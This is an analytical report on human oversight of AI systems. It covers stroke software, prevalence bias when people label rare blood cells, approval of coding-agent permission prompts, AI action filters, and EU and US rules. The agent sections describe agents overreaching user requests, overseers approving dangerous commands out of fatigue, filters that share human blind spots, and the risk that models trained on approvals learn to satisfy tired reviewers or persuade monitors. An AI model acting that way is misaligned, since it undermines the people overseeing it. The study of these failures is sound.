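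NICE wants future studies to describe the experience of the clinicians involved and to assess performance at hospitals that cannot do thrombectomies. By summer 2024 every stroke centre in England had AI support, so a comparison group without it is hard to find. Stored scans and reports would still allow a direct test of oversight. Specialists who did not know the original findings could re-read every angiogram from a sample of hospitals, including angiograms nobody had flagged, and count how many of the software's misses the local doctors had caught. If doctors caught 60% of the misses at primary centres and 90% at comprehensive ones, about 32 misses from each kind of centre would usually be enough to detect the difference. At the rate of misses Merchant and colleagues found, collecting that many would take about 1,700 scans from each kind of centre.

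## Labelling rare cells for AI training

Training and testing a stroke system both require scans on which people have already labelled the blockages. If the labellers overlook many rare cases, the AI may learn to overlook them too. Testing the AI on labels from the same people would hide the problem, because it would be marked correct when it repeated their misses and charged with a false alarm when it found a case they had overlooked.

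A common safeguard is to collect several labels for each example and take the majority answer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works for blasts, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Its experiments measured how people label images and what AI models learn from the labels. No one in the experiments checked an AI's output, so the findings apply to checking AI output only by analogy.

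### When a majority vote adds misses

The first study reused data from two experiments with university students. *Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making* (Trueblood, 2019) reports that the students trained on labelled images before the main task. In one experiment, 39 students saw blocks of images with 25%, 50% or 75% blasts. In the other, 57 students did two blocks with 50% blasts and then twelve with either 10% or 90%. The researchers told them the percentage before each block and gave no feedback after the practice rounds.

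When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of them. To simulate group decisions, Epping and colleagues drew seven students' answers to each image at random, took the majority, and repeated this 100 times. In most conditions the majority made fewer errors than individuals did. But at 10% prevalence, misses rose steadily as the group grew from one person to seven. False alarms rose in the same way at 90% prevalence.

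Suppose each voter has the same chance p of being right and the voters make independent errors. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The students found 48.9% of blasts, so p is 0.489 and the formula gives 0.117 + 0.367, or about 0.484. A majority vote of three students would therefore miss 51.6% of blasts, and a vote of seven would miss 52.4%. Adding voters increases the misses because p is below 0.5; it would reduce them if p were above 0.5. Low prevalence made all the students less willing to answer "blast", and for many images this was enough to make most of the votes wrong.

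The formula assumes that all voters are equally likely to be right on every image, but some blasts are easier to recognise than others. Suppose students have a 70% chance of recognising each of 60 blasts and a 17% chance of recognising each of another 40. On average, an individual would find about 49 of the 100, much as in the experiment, while a majority vote of seven would find about 53. The majority would be right on most of the easy images and wrong on nearly all the hard ones. An average below one half is therefore a warning that voting may make results worse, but does not guarantee it.

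A platform could also require fewer votes. If two "blast" votes out of seven were enough, misses in this example would fall from 47% to 27%. But if each student mislabelled 10% of normal cells as blasts, the group would mislabel 15% of them, up from 0.3%.

Majority voting can still work well for rare conditions. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined radiologists' independent readings of mammograms and found that a majority rule detected more cancers than single radiologists did. The formula predicts this if each reader finds most cancers alone. An organisation should therefore find out how often its labellers recognise the rare cases before relying on votes.

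### Expert labellers

Experts would probably produce better labels but still show some of the same bias. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, on images of the same kind. The professionals classified 80% of cells correctly and the novices 68%. When the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% and participants got feedback after every answer, both groups became less willing to say "blast". The shift was smaller among the professionals, but it was significant both for those who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year and for those who reviewed fewer than 500.

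Without feedback, neither group reliably changed its criterion. Nobody had told them what proportion of the cells were blasts, so they had little way of noticing when the proportion changed. But removing feedback does not reliably prevent misses. The students in the first study received no feedback during the main task and still missed half the blasts, because they knew the prevalence. Professional labellers may also bring expectations from their jobs. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the professionals who began without feedback already leaned towards "not a blast" when half the cells were blasts.

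### Changing the feedback

If feedback teaches people how often to say "blast", a platform can change how often they say it without changing the images it needs labelled. Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the paper's authors list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. Of 803 app users who took part in an earlier experiment, reported in Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, 337 were medical students, 54 were doctors and 145 had no medical experience.

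The new experiment had 290 participants. A third of the images they saw had known answers, which the app revealed after each response and used to rank participants, much as airports use inserted threat images to train and assess screeners. The other two-thirds represented the real work and came without feedback. In every condition, 20% of these images showed blasts. The researchers varied the share of blasts among the feedback images and whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

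| Type of answer | Blasts among feedback images | Participants | Blasts missed by individuals | False alarms by individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 20% | 75 | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 67 | Fewer | More |
| Probability | 20% | 75 | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Probability | 50% | 73 | Fewer | More |

For this comparison, a probability above 50% counts as "blast". Balanced feedback, with blasts in half of the feedback images, made misses and false alarms much more equal. It also raised the share of blasts among all the images people saw from 20% to 30%, so the feedback itself may not explain the whole change.

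Balanced feedback can add many false alarms because normal cells are much more common than blasts. A worker at the midpoints of the ranges in the table would miss 37.5% of blasts and raise false alarms on 12.5% of normal cells, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 by the standard formulas. If balanced feedback made the two error rates equal without changing d′, both would be about 23%. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, the worker would miss 29 fewer blasts and raise 85 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least three times as harmful as a false alarm, which is plausible for leukaemia but not for every labelling job.

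The effect of balanced feedback may last beyond the session. In Wolfe's experiment, people who had just labelled a set of skin images with feedback were more willing to report melanoma in their next set if half of the earlier images had shown melanoma, and less willing if 20% had. The gap between sets ranged from minutes to days, but its length made no significant difference. A platform could therefore begin with a balanced practice session instead of mixing extra rare cases into the work. It should also expect habits from one contest to carry over into the next.

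### Asking for probabilities

A yes-or-no answer doesn't record how unsure the labeller was. If three people put the chance that a cell is a blast at 45%, 45% and 90%, a majority vote gives "not a blast", but the average is 60%. *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with 400 online workers. Individuals were right 66.3% of the time with either type of answer, but combining their answers gave 82.9% accuracy with yes-or-no choices and 88.2% with probabilities.

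In the field experiment, Epping and colleagues combined nine answers per image. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, a majority vote on yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts. This was better than a typical individual, as the voting formula predicts when each person finds more than half of the blasts. But nine independent voters who each missed 37.5% of blasts would together miss only about 22%, so the workers probably tended to overlook the same cells. Averaging probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no votes led to far fewer missed blasts.

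### Recalibration in log-odds

Probabilities can also be corrected afterwards. If cells that people rate at 36% turn out to be blasts 75% of the time, the platform can replace 36% with 75%. Epping and colleagues did this with a formula that works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α · ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

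Here p is the original probability and f the corrected one. β moves all the answers up or down, and α spreads them out or draws them together. The researchers estimated both from the feedback images, for which they knew the correct answers.

With illustrative values of α = 3 and β = 2.8, a label of 36% has log-odds of ln(0.36 / 0.64) = −0.575. Multiplying by 3 and adding 2.8 gives 1.07, which converts back to about 75%. A label of 10% becomes 2%. Any original label above 28% ends up above 50%, so for yes-or-no decisions the correction is equivalent to lowering the cutoff from 50% to 28%.

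The researchers first corrected each person's answers separately, then averaged nine of them, and finally corrected the averages. With 20% blasts in the feedback, the results were:

| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | About 58% | About 3% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no majority | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected one by one | About 55% | Under 3% |
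| Nine people, corrected one by one and then as a group | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting each person's judgements made misses much more common. Epping and colleagues suggest that this step can overcorrect and may be unstable when each person has seen few feedback images. The threshold rule for an ideal observer offers a simpler explanation. At 20% prevalence, with both errors equally bad, someone with a d′ of 1.5 should miss about 58% of blasts and wrongly flag about 5% of normal cells, which is close to the observed error rates. A weak judge's calibrated probabilities rarely exceed 50% for a rare condition, so a 50% cutoff misses most blasts.

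Averaging people's answers does not fix this. Suppose three people each put the chance of a blast at 40%, when 20% of cells are blasts. Each has evidence that raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 2.67. If their evidence is independent, together it raises the odds by 2.67³, or about 19, which makes the chance of a blast 83%, but the average of their answers is still 40%. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that this is a general weakness of averaging, which can leave the combined forecast badly calibrated even when every individual forecast is ideal. A review, *Forecast combinations* (2022), adds that averaging can improve calibration when individuals are overconfident. Correcting each person's answers removes that overconfidence, which may be why the averages of corrected answers were the worst calibrated of all the labels.

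The group correction worked because nine people together could separate blasts from normal cells far better than one could, and only the cutoff was wrong. Compared with the yes-or-no majority, it would find 38 more blasts in 1,000 images, with at most 24 extra false alarms. A lower cutoff for the yes-or-no votes, such as three out of nine, might achieve part of this gain more simply. The researchers did not try this, though it would be a fairer comparison than a simple majority.

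### What the neural networks learned

Epping and colleagues then trained neural networks on each set of labels, tested them on new images and scored them against the experts' answers. The networks largely reproduced the labellers' pattern of errors. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the networks trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly less than the 28% mislabelled in the training data. A network can sometimes recognise a mislabelled blast because it resembles others that people labelled correctly.

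Improving the labels improved the networks trained on them. Balanced feedback made the networks' misses and false alarms more equal, and training on probability labels instead of yes-or-no labels reduced misses. Among the networks trained on labels from the 20% feedback condition, those that used the group correction missed the fewest blasts. A companion paper, *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, also found that models trained on corrected probabilities were more accurate.

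The networks' probabilities were less reliable than their training labels, so a developer would need to check and correct the probabilities too. Otherwise, an overseer who sees "30% chance of a blast" may dismiss a cell that deserves a second look.

### Conditions much rarer than one in five

Positives are much rarer in real screening than the 20% share that the DiagnosUs workers saw. Wolfe gives about 0.5% as the share of breast-screening images with cancer, which is 40 times lower. At that rate, labellers would probably miss a larger share of positives than the DiagnosUs workers did.

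False alarms would also matter more. With a 9% miss rate and a 3% false alarm rate, 88% of the cells labelled as blasts in the experiment would really be blasts. If the same error rates held at 0.5% prevalence, only 13% would be. Unless experts checked the positive labels first, a network would then be trained on more than six false examples of the condition for every real one.

Both remedies also need a stock of rare cases with known answers. The experiment had 116 blasts for feedback. At 0.5% prevalence, experts would have to check about 23,000 images to find that many. Balanced feedback images also complicate recalibration, because the correction has to suit the prevalence in real work. A cell with a 75% chance of being a blast in a balanced set has odds of 3 to 1. In a stream with 20% blasts, the same evidence gives odds of 3 to 4, or 43%, and at 0.5% it gives about 1.5%. Epping and colleagues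 recommend keeping a separate set of test images that matches the real prevalence.

Recalibration cannot supply knowledge that the labellers lack. It does not change how the images rank, so a blast that people rate below most normal cells will still rank below them. If nearly everyone mistakes an unusual kind of blast for a normal cell, and the group label gives it a 5% probability of being a blast, the illustrative correction above would lower that to 0.2%. To find such cases, a developer could ask specialists to label a random sample of the images the group most confidently labelled normal, and use any blasts they find to train the labellers.

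## Approving the actions of AI agents

People who use AI agents have to judge what a system is about to do while their own work waits, whereas labellers prepare examples for a system that others will use later. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, edit files, run commands and use the internet, often on the user's own computer. Before a step that could do damage, the agent may show a permission prompt with the proposed command, which the user allows or refuses. A user may see hundreds of harmless prompts before one that matters, often in a technical area they do not know.

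Nearly all of the evidence comes from people supervising AI agents or simulations of them, so it applies more directly to AI oversight than the evidence from baggage screening does. However, much of it comes from companies studying their own products.

### What a permission prompt asks of the user

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own computer. To catch this when asked to approve the command, the user has to see that it affects the shared server and compare that with what they asked for. The comparison is easy for the person who made the request, but reading the command takes technical knowledge.

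Some approval prompts leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

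A user can also be an expert in one task and a beginner in the next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts a senior engineer who asks a first question about the programming language Rust as a beginner in that language. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Permission prompts therefore mostly concern the work that users had left to the agent.

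Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. These rates measure finished tasks and do not show how many of the agent's errors each group caught. The ratings were also based partly on how often users corrected the agent, so they may partly reflect how well the session went.

### How often users approve, and what they miss

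Anthropic first reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts, then gave a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Plans concern what the user wants, so they may be easier to judge, but a rejection may only mean that the user prefers a different approach.

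To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

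The testers had no project of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which suggests that many of the testers who approved them had not read them. More technical training would do little to help those testers. The decline could be due to fatigue, or testers may have learned from dozens of harmless prompts that the next one was probably harmless too. Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers cannot calculate the testers' discrimination (d′) or criterion.

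Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be much more careful with its approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. Volunteers reported their own behaviour, but the results give little reason to expect that warning people about the risks will make them read prompts.

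### Why automatic approval and interruption can rise together

Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

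These trends are consistent with a change in how users oversee agents. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but one who has turned off the prompts has to interrupt it. Watching the work as a whole may reveal more than approving each step, because a series of harmless commands can carry out the wrong task. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% when it was about to run a risky command.

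The figures do not show that this method works as well as checking each step. Anthropic's own model classified about a third of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help. Experienced users' turns may also have been longer. In the study of expertise, one message led to about 12 actions when the user was an expert at the task and 5 when the user was a novice. If experienced users resemble the experts and new users resemble the novices, experienced users interrupt about 0.75 times per 100 actions and new users about once.

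Interruption also works only if the user can still undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. For the other 99%, watching and correcting may be enough, but an agent that is about to delete the only copy of a database has to stop for approval first. The best way to compare approval with interruption would be to measure the share of harmful actions that users stopped in time, which neither approval rates nor interruption rates show.

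### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents damage the abilities that oversight depends on. Their case has four main steps:

1. The user has to pursue their own goal and check the agent at the same time, while the agent produces more material than they can follow.
2. Repeated routine prompts lead to approval fatigue, and the user stops paying close attention.
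3. The user does less of the work, so their skills and their grasp of the current task fade, much as Bainbridge argued about plant operators.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train new models, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

There is strong evidence that people often pay little attention to approval prompts. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands and did worse later in the session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. But users reject 39% of plans, so they seem to have stopped paying attention to the prompts without giving up oversight altogether.

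There is much less evidence that people lose skill by supervising agents. The usage data record what people did, but nobody tested how well the same users worked without an agent before and after months of using one. The Polish colonoscopy study made this kind of comparison for a different type of AI, and its result has several possible explanations.

Approvals appear to be a poor training signal. If users approved 97% of harmless actions and, like the testers, 86% of dangerous ones, an approval would multiply the odds that an action was harmless by only about 1.13 (0.97 / 0.86). This supports the concern about training on approvals, but it does not show that any model has learned to exploit tired users. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a potential one.

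They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. People have adapted to some extent, but often by turning off the approval step. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed.

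Mitchell and colleagues propose reducing the number of decisions, for example by reviewing a finished batch of changes together. They also propose keeping the reviewer alert or independent through breaks, rotation and giving the review to someone who does not benefit from approval. Another suggestion is to plant known errors and see whether users notice. Anthropic's experiment shows a safe way to do this, because it changed only the text of the prompt and never ran a dangerous command.

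### Filtering out the harmless prompts

Developers have mostly responded by asking users for approval less often. One method is a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections an agent can reach so that actions inside it can run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

Another method is to have a second AI model review actions in place of the user. OpenAI introduced this in Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them, and the second model reviewed the other 720. It refused 7, and the agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those, so 3 reached the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, a similar filter, the default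 for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans.

In theory, asking reviewers to approve fewer actions could improve each decision. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action, to a minimum of 20%. In the simulation, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw all 125 actions, and 42% got through when the reviewer saw only the 64% that seemed riskiest. The improvement follows from the assumed decline in reliability, which Turan did not measure in people. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so real reviewers may have much less reliability to preserve by reviewing fewer actions.

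Filtering also changes prevalence. Claude Code's filter has a fast first check that leans towards blocking, and a slower second check that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. In tests on real actions, the first check alone missed 6.6% of harmful actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. With both checks, the filter missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. If 100 of 10,000 actions were harmful, and the user had to decide on every flagged action, the results would be:

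| What the user sees | Prompts | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions that run without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 0 |
| Actions flagged by the first check | About 940 | 93 (10%) | 7 |
| Actions flagged by both checks | About 120 | 83 (about two-thirds) | 17 |

The filter therefore makes harmful actions far more common among the prompts that still reach the user, which should make the user more willing to refuse. In practice, Claude Code usually lets the agent look for a safer approach before it asks the user.

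### Whether people refuse more when more prompts are harmful

The closest evidence comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The study analysed 113 people who did not work in software and who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

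| | User decides on every action | Model approves 8 harmless actions first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 |
| Prompts | 18 | 10 |
| Share of prompts that went beyond the request | 39% | 70% |
| Such actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |

Filtering did not make people block more actions. The difference between the groups is small enough to be due to chance, but the threshold rule predicts a large difference in the opposite direction. People who decided on every action refused about 6% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. At that sensitivity, they would have blocked about 83% of the actions that went beyond the request if they had adjusted fully to the higher prevalence.

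Participants may not have noticed the difference, since nobody told them the proportion and they had only 10 prompts to learn it from. Some may also have wanted the extra help. More than 80% in both groups approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Unwanted actions were common in both groups, so the result is also weak evidence about what happens when they are rare.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

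No study found so far has deliberately varied how often users meet a harmful action. Yan compared whole permission systems, and Anthropic showed each tester one dangerous command. A direct test would give two groups the same number of prompts, with harmful commands appearing once in 20 prompts for one group and once in 200 for the other, and then show both groups the same dangerous commands. It would also include harmless commands that look dangerous, to measure false alarms. About 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as 17% versus 5%.

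### When the filter is wrong

Anthropic ran its filter on the same dangerous commands that it had shown the testers:

| | Filter blocked it | Filter allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The filter caught 89% of the commands, far more than the testers did. But the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the filter allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. People and the filter therefore tended to miss the same commands. If a person had also checked every command, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

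Anthropic calls switching to the filter "arguably a regression" for a user who reads every prompt carefully, and advises against using it in place of careful review for high-stakes systems. The estimate that it misses 17% of harmful actions is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample would therefore leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed, like the blocked arteries that both the stroke software and the radiologist overlooked.

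In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The user is the best judge of what they meant, so a system could ask them when an action is dangerous and their consent is doubtful, although this would add some prompts.

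That approach suits people who can understand the possible damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that users without technical training should not have to judge commands. For its office assistant, Claude Cowork, the company relies on a fixed boundary around the files the agent can reach. The boundary works even if the user is not watching, although the agent can still damage files inside it.

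### Critiques for users who cannot judge a command

A second AI could also write a critique to help the user decide. For the command in the first example, it might explain that the deletion would affect everyone on the project and that the user had not mentioned the shared server. A user who could not read the command could still say whether they wanted that deletion.

Neither Anthropic's testers nor Yan's participants received such critiques, so their results do not show how much critiques would help. By analogy with the X-ray experiment described earlier, correct critiques would probably help and wrong ones would probably do harm. Critiques that wrongly call dangerous commands safe can do more harm to better reviewers. If someone catches 14% of dangerous commands, such critiques can lower that rate by at most 14 percentage points, but they can lower the rate of a careful reviewer who catches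 80% by up to 80.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and increase misplaced trust, and that people rarely study them in detail. The source of the explanation also matters. Anthropic's filter does not receive the agent's own messages, because the agent could use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. When engineers included those messages and the outputs of the agent's tools, the filter did worse at catching harmful actions. The reviewer in that case was an AI, but the result is still a good reason to have a separate model write the critique without reading the agent's justification.

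A critique would be safer if the user could check it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. But people also need to know what to look for. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave participants agent-written code that was correct, had an obvious defect, or had a silent defect that passed the provided tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes what is probably the same experiment, in which 36 people confidently missed silent defects because they ran generic checks.

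A critic could suggest a more specific check, such as an input likely to make the code fail. If the code handled that input correctly, the user would have reason to doubt the criticism. Before running a command that deletes files, the agent could list every file the command would remove, so that the user could spot any they wanted to keep.

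## Should one AI system carry different safeguards at different sites?

Developers usually sell the same AI system to all customers, as they do with stroke software and coding agents. An organisation that runs one system at several sites therefore has to decide whether its overseers need the same safeguards at every site. The main rules on oversight allow safeguards to differ between sites but contain little guidance on how they should differ.

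### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties cover high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices and AI for certain sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by face). It divides these duties between the provider that develops the system and the deployer, such as a hospital, that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system.

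The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions but can decide how to organise their own staff.

A hospital where doctors see an unusual type of bleed four times a year is arguably a different context of use from one where they see it every week. But neither article mentions how many cases of a given type an overseer has handled, and a small hospital could argue that any qualified doctor is competent. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on both articles, which could settle the point.

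A provider could settle the question sooner through its instructions. For example, a stroke-software company could require doctors who had read few angiograms in the past year to send every scan to a specialist, and deployers would have to comply. The company might then lose customers to a competitor with less demanding instructions.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers, because automation bias also depends on the setting in which a system is used. The Act's duty to keep overseers aware of the bias looks especially weak for rare cases. In experiments with simulated mammogram prompts, even a strong warning did not significantly reduce missed cancers when cancers were uncommon.

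### When the duties apply

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the later date applies to medical devices.

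Many systems will be exempt even then. If a provider sold the first unit of a model before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules will not cover that model until its design changes significantly. A small hospital could therefore install an older model in 2029 without any duty under the Act to assign competent overseers. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. Those systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

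The Commission can also limit Article 14 for regulated products if other product law gives equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the duty to assign competent people would remain.

Providers and deployers already have a related duty to support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of the staff's experience and the context of use. The European Union softened this duty in 2026, and organisations no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty would also do little for an overseer who has rarely seen an unusual bleed, because knowing how an AI system works is different from knowing what such a bleed looks like.

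### American guidance and the cost of local validation

In the United States, the most prominent guidance on hospital AI comes from the Joint Commission, the main hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen summarise the two groups' 2025 recommendations in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. Each hospital should set up a committee to govern AI, test systems on its own patients' data before use, monitor them afterwards, and train staff for their particular roles. Monitoring should be more frequent where the AI affects patient care more directly.

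CHAI says the guidance can be adapted for organisations at any stage of adopting AI, but Palmieri and colleagues doubt that small hospitals can follow it. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many are likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances. Of the hospitals already using AI, 61% had checked its accuracy locally and 44% had used their own data to check it for bias.

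At the time, the guidance was not part of the Joint Commission's accreditation requirements, but courts may still refer to it when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care. A hospital that cannot afford the recommended checks would then face greater legal risk, although courts may take its resources into account.

The Joint Commission has since launched a certification programme, which Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes as open to critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. According to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026), the programme is voluntary and assesses the organisation, not individual AI products or their uses. A certified hospital could therefore have good policies but doctors who cannot recognise the software's mistakes.

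Palmieri and colleagues would prefer a central body to do much of the testing once, just as hospitals rely on state licensing boards to vet doctors. This makes sense for measuring how often the software is wrong. But a central body cannot find out whether the doctors at a particular hospital notice its errors, and that part of the risk probably varies most between sites.

### Two hospitals with the same system

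An invented example shows how the risk can differ. A specialist site handles 1,000 cases of one type a year. A low-exposure site, where overseers seldom meet the type, handles 20. The AI system is wrong in 4% of cases at both, but overseers miss 30% of its errors at the specialist site and 70% at the other. The number of errors that get through is

undetected errors per year = cases of the type × AI error rate × overseer miss rate

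| | Specialist site | Low-exposure site |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of the type per year | 1,000 | 20 |
| AI errors per year | 40 | 0.8 |
| Errors that overseers miss | 30% | 70% |
| Undetected errors per year | 12 | 0.56 |
| Undetected errors as a share of cases | 1.2% | 2.8% |

A patient at the low-exposure site faces more than twice the risk, but the specialist site has 21 times as many undetected errors. A regulator would concentrate on the specialist site if it looked only at total harm, and on the low-exposure site if it looked only at the risk to each patient.

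The number of small hospitals also matters. Fifty low-exposure sites would together handle 1,000 cases, as many as the specialist site, but would have 28 undetected errors compared with the specialist site's 12. None of the fifty would have enough errors to attract attention.

The best safeguard for each site depends partly on whether the safeguard's cost is fixed or rises with the number of cases. Suppose a measure halves the share of AI errors that overseers miss. It would prevent 6 undetected errors a year at the specialist site and 0.28 at the low-exposure site. If every site paid the same fixed price, as it might for a training course, the specialist site would prevent far more errors for the same money. If the cost depended on the number of cases, as with a second reading by a remote expert, the low-exposure site would gain more, because a thousand second readings would prevent 14 undetected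 errors there and 6 at the specialist site.

The example assumes the AI is equally accurate at both sites, but different scanners or patients could make it less accurate at one.

### Why small hospitals cannot measure this alone

The low-exposure site has no practical way of finding out that its overseers miss 70% of the AI's errors. To estimate a miss rate m to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, it would need to observe

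n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) / 0.1²

errors. With m at 0.7, n is about 81. At 0.8 AI errors a year, collecting them would take 101 years, whereas the specialist site would need two.

Measuring the AI's own error rate would also take too long at the low-exposure site. Estimating an error rate of 4% to within two percentage points takes about 369 cases, which the specialist site sees in under five months and the low-exposure site in 18 years. Even with unlimited money, a small hospital therefore could not validate the AI locally on rare case types.

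One year without undetected errors at the low-exposure site is weak evidence that its overseers are competent. The site would have such a year 57% of the time if they missed 70% of errors, and 79% of the time if they missed 30%.

Incident reports will not fill the gap either. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, warn that existing reporting systems may miss consistent AI errors, partly because patients often do not know that AI was involved. They suggest giving staff simple feedback buttons to flag strange outputs. These could reveal many problems, but overseers can flag only the errors they notice.

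Small hospitals could pool their cases. Together, about 100 similar sites would have 81 AI errors in a year, and 34 sites would have that many in three years. Experts would have to re-read about 2,000 cases to find the errors, including those that nobody reported. The result would be an average across sites, so it could show that low-exposure sites in general need help but not which of them need it most.

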